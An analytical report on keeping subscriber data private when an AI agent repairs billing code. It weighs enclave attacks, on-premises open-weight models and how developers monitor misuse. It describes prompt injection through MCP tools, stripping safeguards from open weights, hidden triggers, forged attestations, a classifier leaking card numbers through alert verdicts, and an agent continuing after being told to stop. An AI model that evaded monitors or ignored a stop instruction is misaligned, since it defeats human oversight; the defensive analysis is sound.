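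### When the suspect owns the building

Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever guards the machines. If the developer rents its servers from a cloud company, a dishonest developer would have to get somebody into that company's data centre, and an intruder who broke in over the internet couldn't plug in a circuit board. But the cloud company's own staff could plug one in. KU Leuven names maintenance workers and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for a physical attack, and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

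The subscription company wants to keep the developer out, but if the developer owns the data centre, it already has everything these attacks require. It can open the servers, it controls their operating systems, and nobody will interrupt it.

A malicious developer would need to extract the attestation key from only one genuine machine. It could then run the model on ordinary machines and sign an attestation that passed the customer's checks. The company's client would then encrypt the subscribers' records with a key that the developer could use to read them.

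The threat model in *OpenPcc* includes a cloud operator that colludes with the service provider. The paper concludes that the two couldn't forge an attestation because they couldn't get the necessary keys out of the chips. But its prototype uses the same generation of Intel server processor on which Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack. The performance figures are still valid, but this part of the security argument holds only if someone trustworthy guards the server.

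Chuang and colleagues describe two partial remedies. A client can accept attestations only from machines that it can verify are in a secure cloud data centre, or only from listed processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects are adopting these checks. To rely on them, the subscription company would have to choose a developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre, and trust the owner of that data centre, which is often the cloud company that the TEE was supposed to keep out.

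The physical attacks matter most to a company that suspects the developer, or a government with access to the developer's buildings. They matter much less to a company that mainly fears a network breach or a court order for stored logs, since neither normally involves taking a server apart.

### Attacks through software and timing

Some attacks need no physical access. *Fabricked* (2026) broke SEV-SNP by misrouting some of the processor's memory requests while the protection was starting up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host could use the flaw to read protected memory and forge attestations. The attack works through firmware that the cloud provider controls. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is meant to withstand this attack, unlike the physical ones.

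Unmitigated Risk lists another AMD flaw, StackWarp, from January 2026. It let the host interfere with a program running inside a protected virtual machine and affected five processor generations.

Manufacturers can often fix flaws like these with updates, but the customer's client has to reject machines that haven't installed them. In 2022, researchers found that vulnerable Intel machines still passed attestation as trusted months after the flaws became public. The client in *OpenPcc* accepts machines that Intel's service marks as out of date. That may be acceptable in a prototype, but a company protecting payment records should set a stricter rule.

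An attacker can also recover a prompt without breaking the encryption. To turn text into tokens, the model's software looks up pieces of it in a table, and the pattern of lookups depends on the words. TDXRay, an attack by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, Google and other institutions, observes this pattern from the host machine. *OTRO* (2026) reports that TDXRay reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals while all the virtual machine's memory stayed encrypted. The billing agent's prompts would include subscribers' names and payments.

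A developer that controls its own host machines could carry out such an attack, as could an intruder who gained the same control. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope, and advises programmers to write software whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. AMD's *SNPeek* responds similarly to a toolkit for finding such leaks on AMD machines, but also mentions some new protections in the company's latest processors. *OTRO* explores a tokenizer that makes its lookups in a pattern unrelated to the text, which would close this leak.

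Customers sharing a machine may also learn about each other's activity. *PAGE404* (2026) studied a GPU that NVIDIA's software had divided between customers. One customer could tell which kind of program another was running about 90% of the time, and could estimate how many tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. The test used ordinary GPU partitions rather than confidential mode, and it revealed the length of the text but not the words.

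Agents make many more requests than chatbots do, so their traffic reveals more. Forough and colleagues point out that an operator who can't read any message may still see which tools an agent uses, how many rounds a task takes and how much data moves each time. Someone watching the billing agent might notice a visit to the ticket system, a long series of test runs and an upload at midnight, and guess that the company had a serious billing fault. A system can hide some of this by padding messages to a standard size or sending dummy requests, but both add delay and expense.

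### What an agent adds

Most of this evidence concerns a model answering single prompts, without an agent's tools, web requests or saved notes. Forough and colleagues compared seven research systems to find out which parts of an agent a TEE protected. The table counts only the systems they judged to give direct protection.

| Part of the agent | What the system protects | Systems, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
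| Reading | Prompts and documents, from the machines' operator | 3 |
| Planning | The model's weights, from the operator | 3 |
| Planning | The running program, from tampering | 2 |
| Memory | Saved and working data, from the operator | 1 |
| Action | Tool calls, from tampering | 2 |
| Work with other agents | Proof of who sent a message | 2 |
| Work with other agents | Proof of where a result came from | 2 |
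| Work with other agents | Proof that information is current | 0 |
| All parts | Data, from leaks through timing and memory patterns | 0 |

CAEC, the only system the survey credits with directly protecting memory, lets agents on the same device share protected working memory. Two of the survey's three authors helped design CAEC, so an outside assessment would be useful. CAEC doesn't protect agents' long-term memory stores, and according to the survey, neither does any confidential-computing framework in actual use.

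Encrypting the notes wouldn't be enough either, because an operator can restart a protected machine from an old copy. If the billing agent had permission to issue refunds, it might lose its record of a refund and pay the subscriber again. The attestation would still be valid, since the software hadn't changed.

An agent's tools are usually outside the TEE, which can't control what a tool's maker does with the data the tool receives. Attestation can at least help the agent confirm that it has reached the right tool. In tests that the survey cites, attackers could easily impersonate tools connected through the MCP standard when nothing checked the tools' identity.

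A genuine tool can still return a document containing malicious instructions. The survey cites a study of 847 attack scenarios in which MCP's design raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23–41% compared with other ways of connecting the same tools. A TEE does nothing to stop prompt injection, and it also hides a hijacked agent's activity from the operator.

The problem grows when agents pass work to one another. The billing agent might hand the testing to a second agent, which calls a third to read the logs. Each agent can check its neighbour's attestation, but Forough and colleagues found no complete method for verifying the whole chain. They also found no standard way to prove that the last agent's action is still what the engineer asked for.

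Omega, the system that runs agents in a sandbox inside a TEE, comes closest to covering these gaps. It checks every tool call against a written policy before allowing it, and the operator can't tamper with the check. For the billing task, the policy could forbid the agent from contacting any address except the ticket system and the code-hosting service, but the check couldn't distinguish a legitimate repair from a harmful one.

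## What does running the model on one's own premises gain and cost?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the developer's servers can't fully protect the billing records from a developer that can open those servers and attach its own equipment. The subscription company could instead run the model in its own building. It could download an open-weight model or install a closed model whose weights stay encrypted on the company's machines, so that the company can use the model but not copy it.

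### Who receives the prompts to an open-weight model

If the company runs the harness, the sandbox and an open-weight model itself, the rows that the billing agent prints go from one company machine to another. The developer receives no prompts that it could log, lose or hand over, and may not know that the company uses its model. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they use Chinese open-weight models without having paid the developers or signed commercial agreements with them.

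An open-weight model can also run on someone else's machines. Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, run on a service provider's machines in the United States and handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Alibaba doesn't need to see these exchanges, but the service provider operates the machines that process them. If a customer instead buys access to an open-weight model from its developer, the developer receives the prompts, as it would with a closed model.

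### How far open models trail on agent work

By one general measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models at the start of December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

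Other estimates are less favourable. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. A company's own code is more like a private test, so the larger estimate may be safer for planning.

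These measures mix agent work with other abilities. On tests of coding agents, the gap ranges from almost nothing to nearly 28 percentage points. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes two versions of a test in which experienced open-source programmers set the tasks and the standards for accepting a change. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) reports the scores from Moonshot's launch material for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

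| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | 0.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | Kimi K3: 44.2% | 10.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | Kimi K3: 17.7% | 27.8 |

Part of the difference comes from the models, because Cognition's results don't include K3.1 Pro, which is newer than Kimi K3. But the tasks differ too. Cognition points out that a Terminal-Bench prompt can spell out exactly what the program must do, while in FrontierCode the agent has to work out much of this from the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the bug also exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. The engineer at the subscription company would probably just ask the agent to stop the double charges. If the agent fixed the code for monthly plans but missed the same bug in the code for annual plans,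 some subscribers would still pay twice.

Evidence from everyday use falls between these results. The Agent Arena leaderboard rates models by what happens in real users' sessions, including complaints, corrections and failed commands. 问舟 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

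Closed models also fail often on this kind of work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code from real companies, including billing work. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so the figure is rough, but it suggests the company will need someone to review repairs whichever model it chooses. The company could get better evidence for its own purposes by testing both models on a few dozen faults its engineers have already fixed.

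### What the hardware costs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which limits the amount of arithmetic, but the server has to keep all of them ready in memory. At two bytes each, they take up

2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes.

Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the model to 1.4 terabytes, though such heavy compression may make it less accurate than its published scores suggest. The compressed version still needs at least five GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, and more to hold the text of the sessions. The uncompressed version needs at least twenty.

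Whether a server pays for itself depends on how much the company uses it. The following example compares invented costs of running the server with a provider's real prices for the same work.

| Cost of the company's own server (invented) | Per year |
|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server bought for $500,000 and used for four years | $125,000 |
| Electricity, cooling and space | $25,000 |
| Half of one engineer's time | $100,000 |
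| Total | $250,000 |

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the firm's benchmarks cost an average of $2.11 per task on the hosted model at October 2026 prices. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token, so a task using the same number of tokens would cost $4.22. The number of tasks per year at which an on-premises server breaks even is its yearly cost divided by the hosted price per task.

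| What the company would otherwise buy | Price per task | Break-even tasks per year | Per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | $2.11 | about 118,500 | 474 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, using the same number of tokens | $4.22 | about 59,200 | 237 |

The second comparison probably makes the server look like better value than it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. A model that generates fewer tokens could therefore cost twice as much per token but only slightly more per task.

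The server also has to be fast enough to handle the break-even volume of 118,500 tasks a year. Suppose each task produces 40,000 tokens (another invented figure) and all the work is done in 2,000 office hours a year. The server would then have to write about 660 tokens a second, while also reading far more text than it writes. Moonshot's hosted model writes about 77 tokens a second for one user, so the server would have to match eight or nine such sessions at once. A company should measure the speed of the hardware it plans to buy, because a server that manages only half the required rate can't reach the break-even volume during office hours.

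Most companies of this size would run too few tasks for the server to save them money. Twenty engineers who each gave the agent five tasks a day would produce 25,000 tasks a year. Those would cost about $105,500 with Claude Opus 5.5, so the company would be paying an extra $144,500 for the server's privacy. In the earlier example, the subscription company expected to lose $100,000 a year from data exposure. Even if the server removed that exposure completely, it wouldn't be worth the extra cost unless the agent also did much less damage on the company's own machines. The hospital in the same example had $400,000 of exposure, so the server could save it much more than the extra cost.

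A smaller model would make it cheaper to keep data on the premises. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, as listed in its *Open-weight models*. That level of ability may be enough for sorting support tickets. A company could also use a small local model for work on subscribers' records and send its ordinary code to a stronger closed model.

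### Keeping the model server safe

A company that runs the whole agent itself takes on the sandbox duties that Anthropic lists for its self-hosting customers and must also protect a model server. Every team's prompts pass through that server, so its logs could become the company's most sensitive files.

Someone following the setup instructions could easily leave the server open. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows a one-line command that starts the server and an example request that carries no password or key. This is convenient for a test on one machine. But if an engineer then makes the same server available to the whole office, or by mistake to the internet, anyone who can reach it may be able to use it. The company needs to add a login and allow connections only from the harness. Once the weights are in place, the server does not need outbound internet access.

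Another of the page's examples loads the model with the setting `trust_remote_code`, which lets the loading software run code that comes with the weights. The developer never sees a prompt in this arrangement, but its code would run on the machine that processes all of them. An engineer can reduce the risk by reading that code, locking it to an exact version and testing it on a machine with no network connection. The page's command for vLLM, a common program for serving models, doesn't use the setting.

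Updates are also more urgent than they used to be. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could presumably do the same with model-serving software, much of which is open-source. A hosting provider has staff to install fixes within hours, but the half-time engineer in the cost example may be away when one is released.

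The choice of model affects how easily an attacker can turn the agent against its user. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 called the model's overall performance on safeguards and security mixed, but found that it might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) estimates that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost about $4,400. The company should restrict who can replace the weights on its server, since an insider could swap in a version that refuses almost nothing.

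### What the weights might hide

The developer of an open-weight model could have trained it to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular name, date or subject. Nobody can find such behaviour by reading the model's trillions of weights, and a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal it. Poor behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. Bot Mutiny cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The finding doesn't show that the developers planted the weakness, but a company that used the code in its billing system would have the same vulnerability whether or not they did.

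On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, included hidden behaviour among their arguments against Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announces the results of an inquiry that began in April. In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

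The comparison has weaknesses. A company can run a downloaded model with no connection to its maker, and IANS reports that the chairmen accept that hosting such a model on American servers makes users' data much less likely to end up in China. A model can also be easier to replace than a phone network. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

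The chairmen make a stronger case that models are hard to trace. Anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. A customer could therefore be relying on a Chinese model without knowing it. The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, which would help a company check the origin of its tools whatever it thinks of China.

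The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These are recommendations, but a company that sells to federal agencies should consider how quickly it could switch from a Chinese model to another. Bot Mutiny notes that in the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Eleven days after the report, Amazon released Ergo, which gives such companies a stronger American option.

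Responses to the inquiry have followed political lines. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the report and said that companies "will, as always, ignore security" to save money, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In August, Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its choice of experts is no more neutral than the chairmen's. Another think tank, CNAS (2026), argues that wide use of Chinese models can spread security weaknesses and create dependence even if the Chinese government does nothing.

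The origin of the weights is one of several reasons for the subscription company to be cautious. Even with an American model, it would need to review the agent's code and limit outbound traffic.

### Delivering a closed model with its weights sealed

A company that wants to run one of the strongest closed models on its own premises needs the agreement of the developer, which doesn't want to give away the weights. In NVIDIA's reference design, a TEE on the customer's premises protects the developer's weights from the customer. The table shows who controls what when this design is applied to the billing task.

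| Party | What it controls | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The encrypted weights, the software that runs them and the conditions for releasing the key | The company's systems, stored data and logs |
| Subscription company | Who may use the model, where its output goes and what the logs keep | Readable weights and the key to them |
| Whoever operates the machine, such as the company's IT department | The hardware, the network and starting the protected virtual machine | Readable weights, the key and the contents of protected memory |
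| Key-release authority | The list of approved software and the release of the key | By default, administrative control of the machine |

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how the developer would deliver the weights. The developer encrypts and signs them, then packages them as a container image, the standard format for distributing cloud software. The company can copy the image to its own disks but can't decrypt it, because the developer releases the key only to a TEE that has passed attestation, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The company also checks the software before sending any prompts. Red Hat described this as exploratory work, not a supported product.

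Running the model on its own premises gives the company control of the network connection, which it wouldn't have with a TEE in the developer's data centre. Malicious software around the model could send the subscribers' records straight to the developer from that data centre, but on the company's premises it would first have to get past the company's limits on outbound traffic. The company may not be able to read what passes through the connection that fetches the key, so it could allow that connection only at start-up, before the model has received any data.

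The developer takes more risk, because the customer could open the server at leisure and try the cheap physical attacks that have already extracted keys from TEEs. A developer could reasonably limit on-premises deployment to customers it knows well, or to models whose theft it could tolerate.

That may be why the offers from leading developers differ from NVIDIA's design. Under the arrangement Amazon announced on 2 December, Claude can run in a customer's data centre, but on machines that Amazon installs and operates. The records stay in the building, but the customer has to trust Amazon to control the machines. The Pentagon has also run Claude where Anthropic says it could neither see how the model was used nor shut it down, though few companies have the Pentagon's bargaining power. A business offered a sealed model should ask who operates the hardware, who can inspect the software around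 the weights, what leaves the building, and whether the model still works if the developer stops issuing keys.

### When a provider has to withdraw a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). An agent that depended on either model would have been without it for 19 days. Running the harness and the sandbox on the company's own machines wouldn't have helped, because the model itself ran elsewhere.

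The newsletter Memorandum points out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day after restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos took effect. Zhipu released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. A company that had downloaded the model could keep using it during any later dispute between a government and a developer.

A company's continued access to a sealed model is less secure. In Red Hat's design, the machine gets the key only after a successful attestation, so it would presumably have to request the key again after a restart, and a developer under a government order could refuse. The company could protect itself with a contract that places the key service on the company's premises, but the developer would then lose its easiest way to cut off a customer that misused the model.

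Open weights guarantee a company only the version it already has. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, and the House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Later versions may not be available abroad at all. Cheung and Wang (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) expect China to keep releasing basic models freely, but to review the most advanced ones and restrict the most sensitive to domestic use. A company could be left running the same model while its competitors' agents improve.

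A single on-premises server can also fail, and a replacement might take more than 19 days to arrive. If the main worry is losing access, a cheaper precaution is to keep using a hosted closed model and have an open-weight one tested and ready on rented machines. The billing agent could then switch within a day, although the owner of those machines could read the subscribers' records unless the model ran in a TEE.

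## If the developer cannot see the data, who watches the agent?

The subscription company can keep subscribers' records from the model's developer by running an open-weight model in its own building or a closed model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But developers use prompts and session histories to catch people who misuse their models. If an employee used the billing agent to attack another company's servers, the developer could not see the prompts or session history that might reveal it.

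A classifier can check each request as it arrives and block some misuse. This works under zero data retention (ZDR) because the developer doesn't have to store anything. Other misuse is visible only to someone who compares many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples. OpenAI adds a case with no attacker, in which an agent keeps working after its user tells it to stop.

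Stored sessions also let a developer investigate afterwards. Anthropic found the January 2026 test break-in only because it still had the transcripts.

### What developers have caught

The clearest case of agent misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. The agent scanned networks, broke into a server, collected keys and moved through the victim's cloud systems, mostly without instructions. People chose the targets and controlled the final download.

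The attackers used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers in the same study each used. The campaign was unusual because the agent linked the techniques into one operation, and a monitor has to see the whole sequence to notice that. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, and 80% of them had misused Claude Code. The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

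Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic links to state espionage used agents at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, a Chinese app studio had Claude pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange.

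Other cases involved keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One group of criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The subscription company's logs might not show a theft like this, because a thief who calls the model from another computer leaves nothing in the company's session history. The developer receives those requests and is more likely to notice that they look wrong.

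In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform for life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its models, and found that the platform used a ZDR service to hide content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the scientists kept using Claude through partners with ZDR. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. The case shows that a classifier can stop a dangerous request without stored data, but that ZDR can hide what the same people do next.

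OpenAI had reported and disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp rather than with reading prompts. Threat groups also spread their work over several platforms and sometimes several models (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026), so each developer sees only part of an operation.

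These reports are good evidence that monitoring catches serious misuse. They can't show how much it misses, since the developers know only about the cases they found and choose which ones to publish. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted to errors in its monitoring while it was developing Claude Mythos Preview, though it didn't think the errors posed significant risks for a model of that ability.

Monitoring also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's model revealed internal code and working passwords from several large companies. These customers had never chosen Anthropic as a supplier, yet its investigators learned enough about their work to describe it in a public report.

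### Limits on private use of the strongest models

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's 30-day storage rule applies to models it considers much more capable than earlier ones. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

The rule applies on other companies' clouds too. On Amazon Bedrock, customers must accept a data setting before they can use Claude Fable 5. AWS says the setting instructs it to retain data and share that data with model providers as they require. Anthropic says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's systems examine the data within AWS, but a company that chose Bedrock to keep its records from Anthropic should ask what the setting allows.

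The temporary ZDR option for the Fable models is for customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it if somebody misuses it.

OpenAI wants to keep offering ZDR on its frontier models, but it makes exceptions for hacking skills. Its Daybreak programme gives approved organisations access to models for defensive security work, but OpenAI specifies that approval doesn't include ZDR. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI warned it might also limit the use of an earlier model, which refused fewer security requests, where it couldn't see how the model was being used.

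The evidence for Anthropic's rule is indirect. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in its September report involved the Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic cites the stronger safeguards on those models, but the report would look the same if Anthropic had failed to detect their misuse. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to watch its traffic. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in which the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train rival models. Anthropic argues that this copying is also a safety problem, because the copied models don't inherit Claude's safeguards.

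### Leaving the evidence with the customer

An automated monitor usually needs a person to check its alerts. Suppose the subscription company's agents do 25,000 tasks a year and five of them are harmful. A monitor catches 80% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others (all these figures are invented). The number of alerts is

0.8 × 5 + 0.01 × 24,995 ≈ 4 + 250 = 254.

Only about one alert in 64 is real, and someone has to read the sessions to find out which ones are. With both developers' new privacy products, the customer has to do that reading.

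With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's systems analyse a rolling window of the data that the customer stores for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the alerts go straight to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The company planned to introduce the product in phases from autumn 2026.

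OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

These arrangements suit a company whose agent has gone wrong or whose key has been stolen. They work less well if the customer itself is misusing the model. A platform like the one in the chikungunya case would receive the evidence against itself and could delete it. OpenAI would at least get a signal and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn. Both companies restrict the products to eligible customers, so they depend partly on checking who those customers are.

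Misuse spread over many customers is harder still to detect. If each customer's data is in a separate cloud account, the developer has to combine some information from all of them to see the pattern. It may not need the prompts, since Anthropic already uses metadata, the information about a request other than its content, to find networks of fraudulent accounts. But any system that detects behaviour over time has to store some information about it, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible and thinks the difficulty will be proving that it works as described. OpenAI hadn't published the technical details when it previewed the system in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

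### Classifiers inside the TEE

Attestation could supply some of that proof. The classifier would run in the same TEE as the model, read each prompt and release only a verdict. The hardware would sign a statement identifying the classifier, so the developer would know that the customer hadn't switched it off and the customer would know which program was reading its prompts.

*KNOX* (2026) describes a system that runs both the model and a program that enforces a policy on it inside a protected virtual machine and GPU. Outsiders receive a signed record of what the system did, but the prompts and weights are readable only inside. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that an agent's guardrail ran. This doesn't show that the guardrail made the right decision, so a classifier that misses a slow theft of subscribers' records would still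 pass attestation.

The customer wants to inspect the classifier's code, as with any program that reads its prompts, but the developer would rather keep the code secret so that attackers can't study its weak points. One compromise would be to put the secret classifier inside a published program that lets out only a verdict from a short list.

Even a short verdict can leak data. If there are *n* possible verdicts, each one can carry up to log₂ *n* bits of information. With eight categories and four levels of severity, that is

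log₂(8 × 4) = 5 bits.

A 16-digit card number takes about 54 bits, so a malicious classifier could send one out in 11 false alerts. The company could catch this if it received a copy of every alert, and the published program could limit how many alerts the classifier can send per day.

If the TEE is on the customer's premises, a dishonest customer could open the machine. *KNOX* relies on Intel's TDX, one of the TEEs from which researchers have extracted signing keys. A customer with such a key could forge a clean record for an agent that was attacking someone. If the TEE is in the developer's own data centre, the developer could forge the statement about which classifier is reading the prompts.

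### Summaries of many conversations

A developer can learn how people generally use its model without having an employee read conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this, now called Anthropic Insights. The system works in four main steps.

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
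3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
4. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Anthropic's analysts see the descriptions and have used them to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines, although its conversations hadn't looked suspicious individually. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test, the system assigned 94% of almost 20,000 invented chats to the right category.

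Clio hides conversations from Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic's computers still have to process them in readable form. The published results exclude business customers, so they provide little evidence of how well Clio would work on agents like the one that repairs the billing code. Clio could show that many companies were using agents for billing work, but if only one company's agent stole records, step 2 would probably discard the evidence.

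The privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. When Tamkin and colleagues checked the output from 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) then attacked their own copy of the system. They knew each invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The success rate fell when the system analysed more chats at once, but the model that was supposed to catch private information missed major leaks.

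Anthropic began letting outside researchers use the system in August 2026, after an outside audit in which the testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider what attackers could do with the pilot's wider access. Their experiment didn't involve Anthropic's live system or real patients, so it shows a weakness in the design, not a leak.

### The customer and the outside auditor

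The subscription company is in the best position to notice that its agent is misbehaving, because it knows what it asked the agent to do. If it runs the harness, it also has the full session history. It could set an alert for any session in which the billing agent opens the old customer file, contacts a new address or changes code outside the billing folder. A second model under the company's control could compare each command with the engineer's request.

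The company using the agent can monitor it. This reveals nothing new to the developer, but the company needs skilled staff and can't compare its own sessions with attacks on other companies.

An outside auditor could check work that neither the developer nor the customer wants to show the other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running such audits inside a TEE. The auditor would need to be able to rebuild the software from its source and confirm that no administrator could log in and change the code after the hardware measured it.

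*Beyond Training* (2026) separates monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which provides evidence that the report is true. It suggests that a regulator could require attested inference within two to three years by having companies adapt existing technology. The regulator could then check whether a particular model produced an answer, but somebody would still have to examine the session to judge whether the billing agent should have uploaded a particular file.

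| Arrangement | What it reveals, and to whom | Who can check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stores prompts for 30 days | All content, to the developer's systems; flagged content, to approved reviewers | The developer; some customers can see access logs | Misuse that moves to another developer's model |
| Customer stores the data; developer's systems scan it | Alerts, to the customer; category and severity, to OpenAI in its version | The customer can check the alerts, but not what the scan missed | A dishonest customer; patterns across customers |
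| Classifier inside a TEE | A verdict, to whoever the design names | Anyone who can inspect and rebuild the software | Errors by the classifier; forged attestations |
| Clio | Descriptions of groups, to analysts and approved researchers | Mostly Anthropic; auditors it invites | Rare misuse by one customer |
| Customer's own monitoring | Everything, to the customer | The customer and any auditor it hires | Stolen keys used elsewhere; misuse by the customer |
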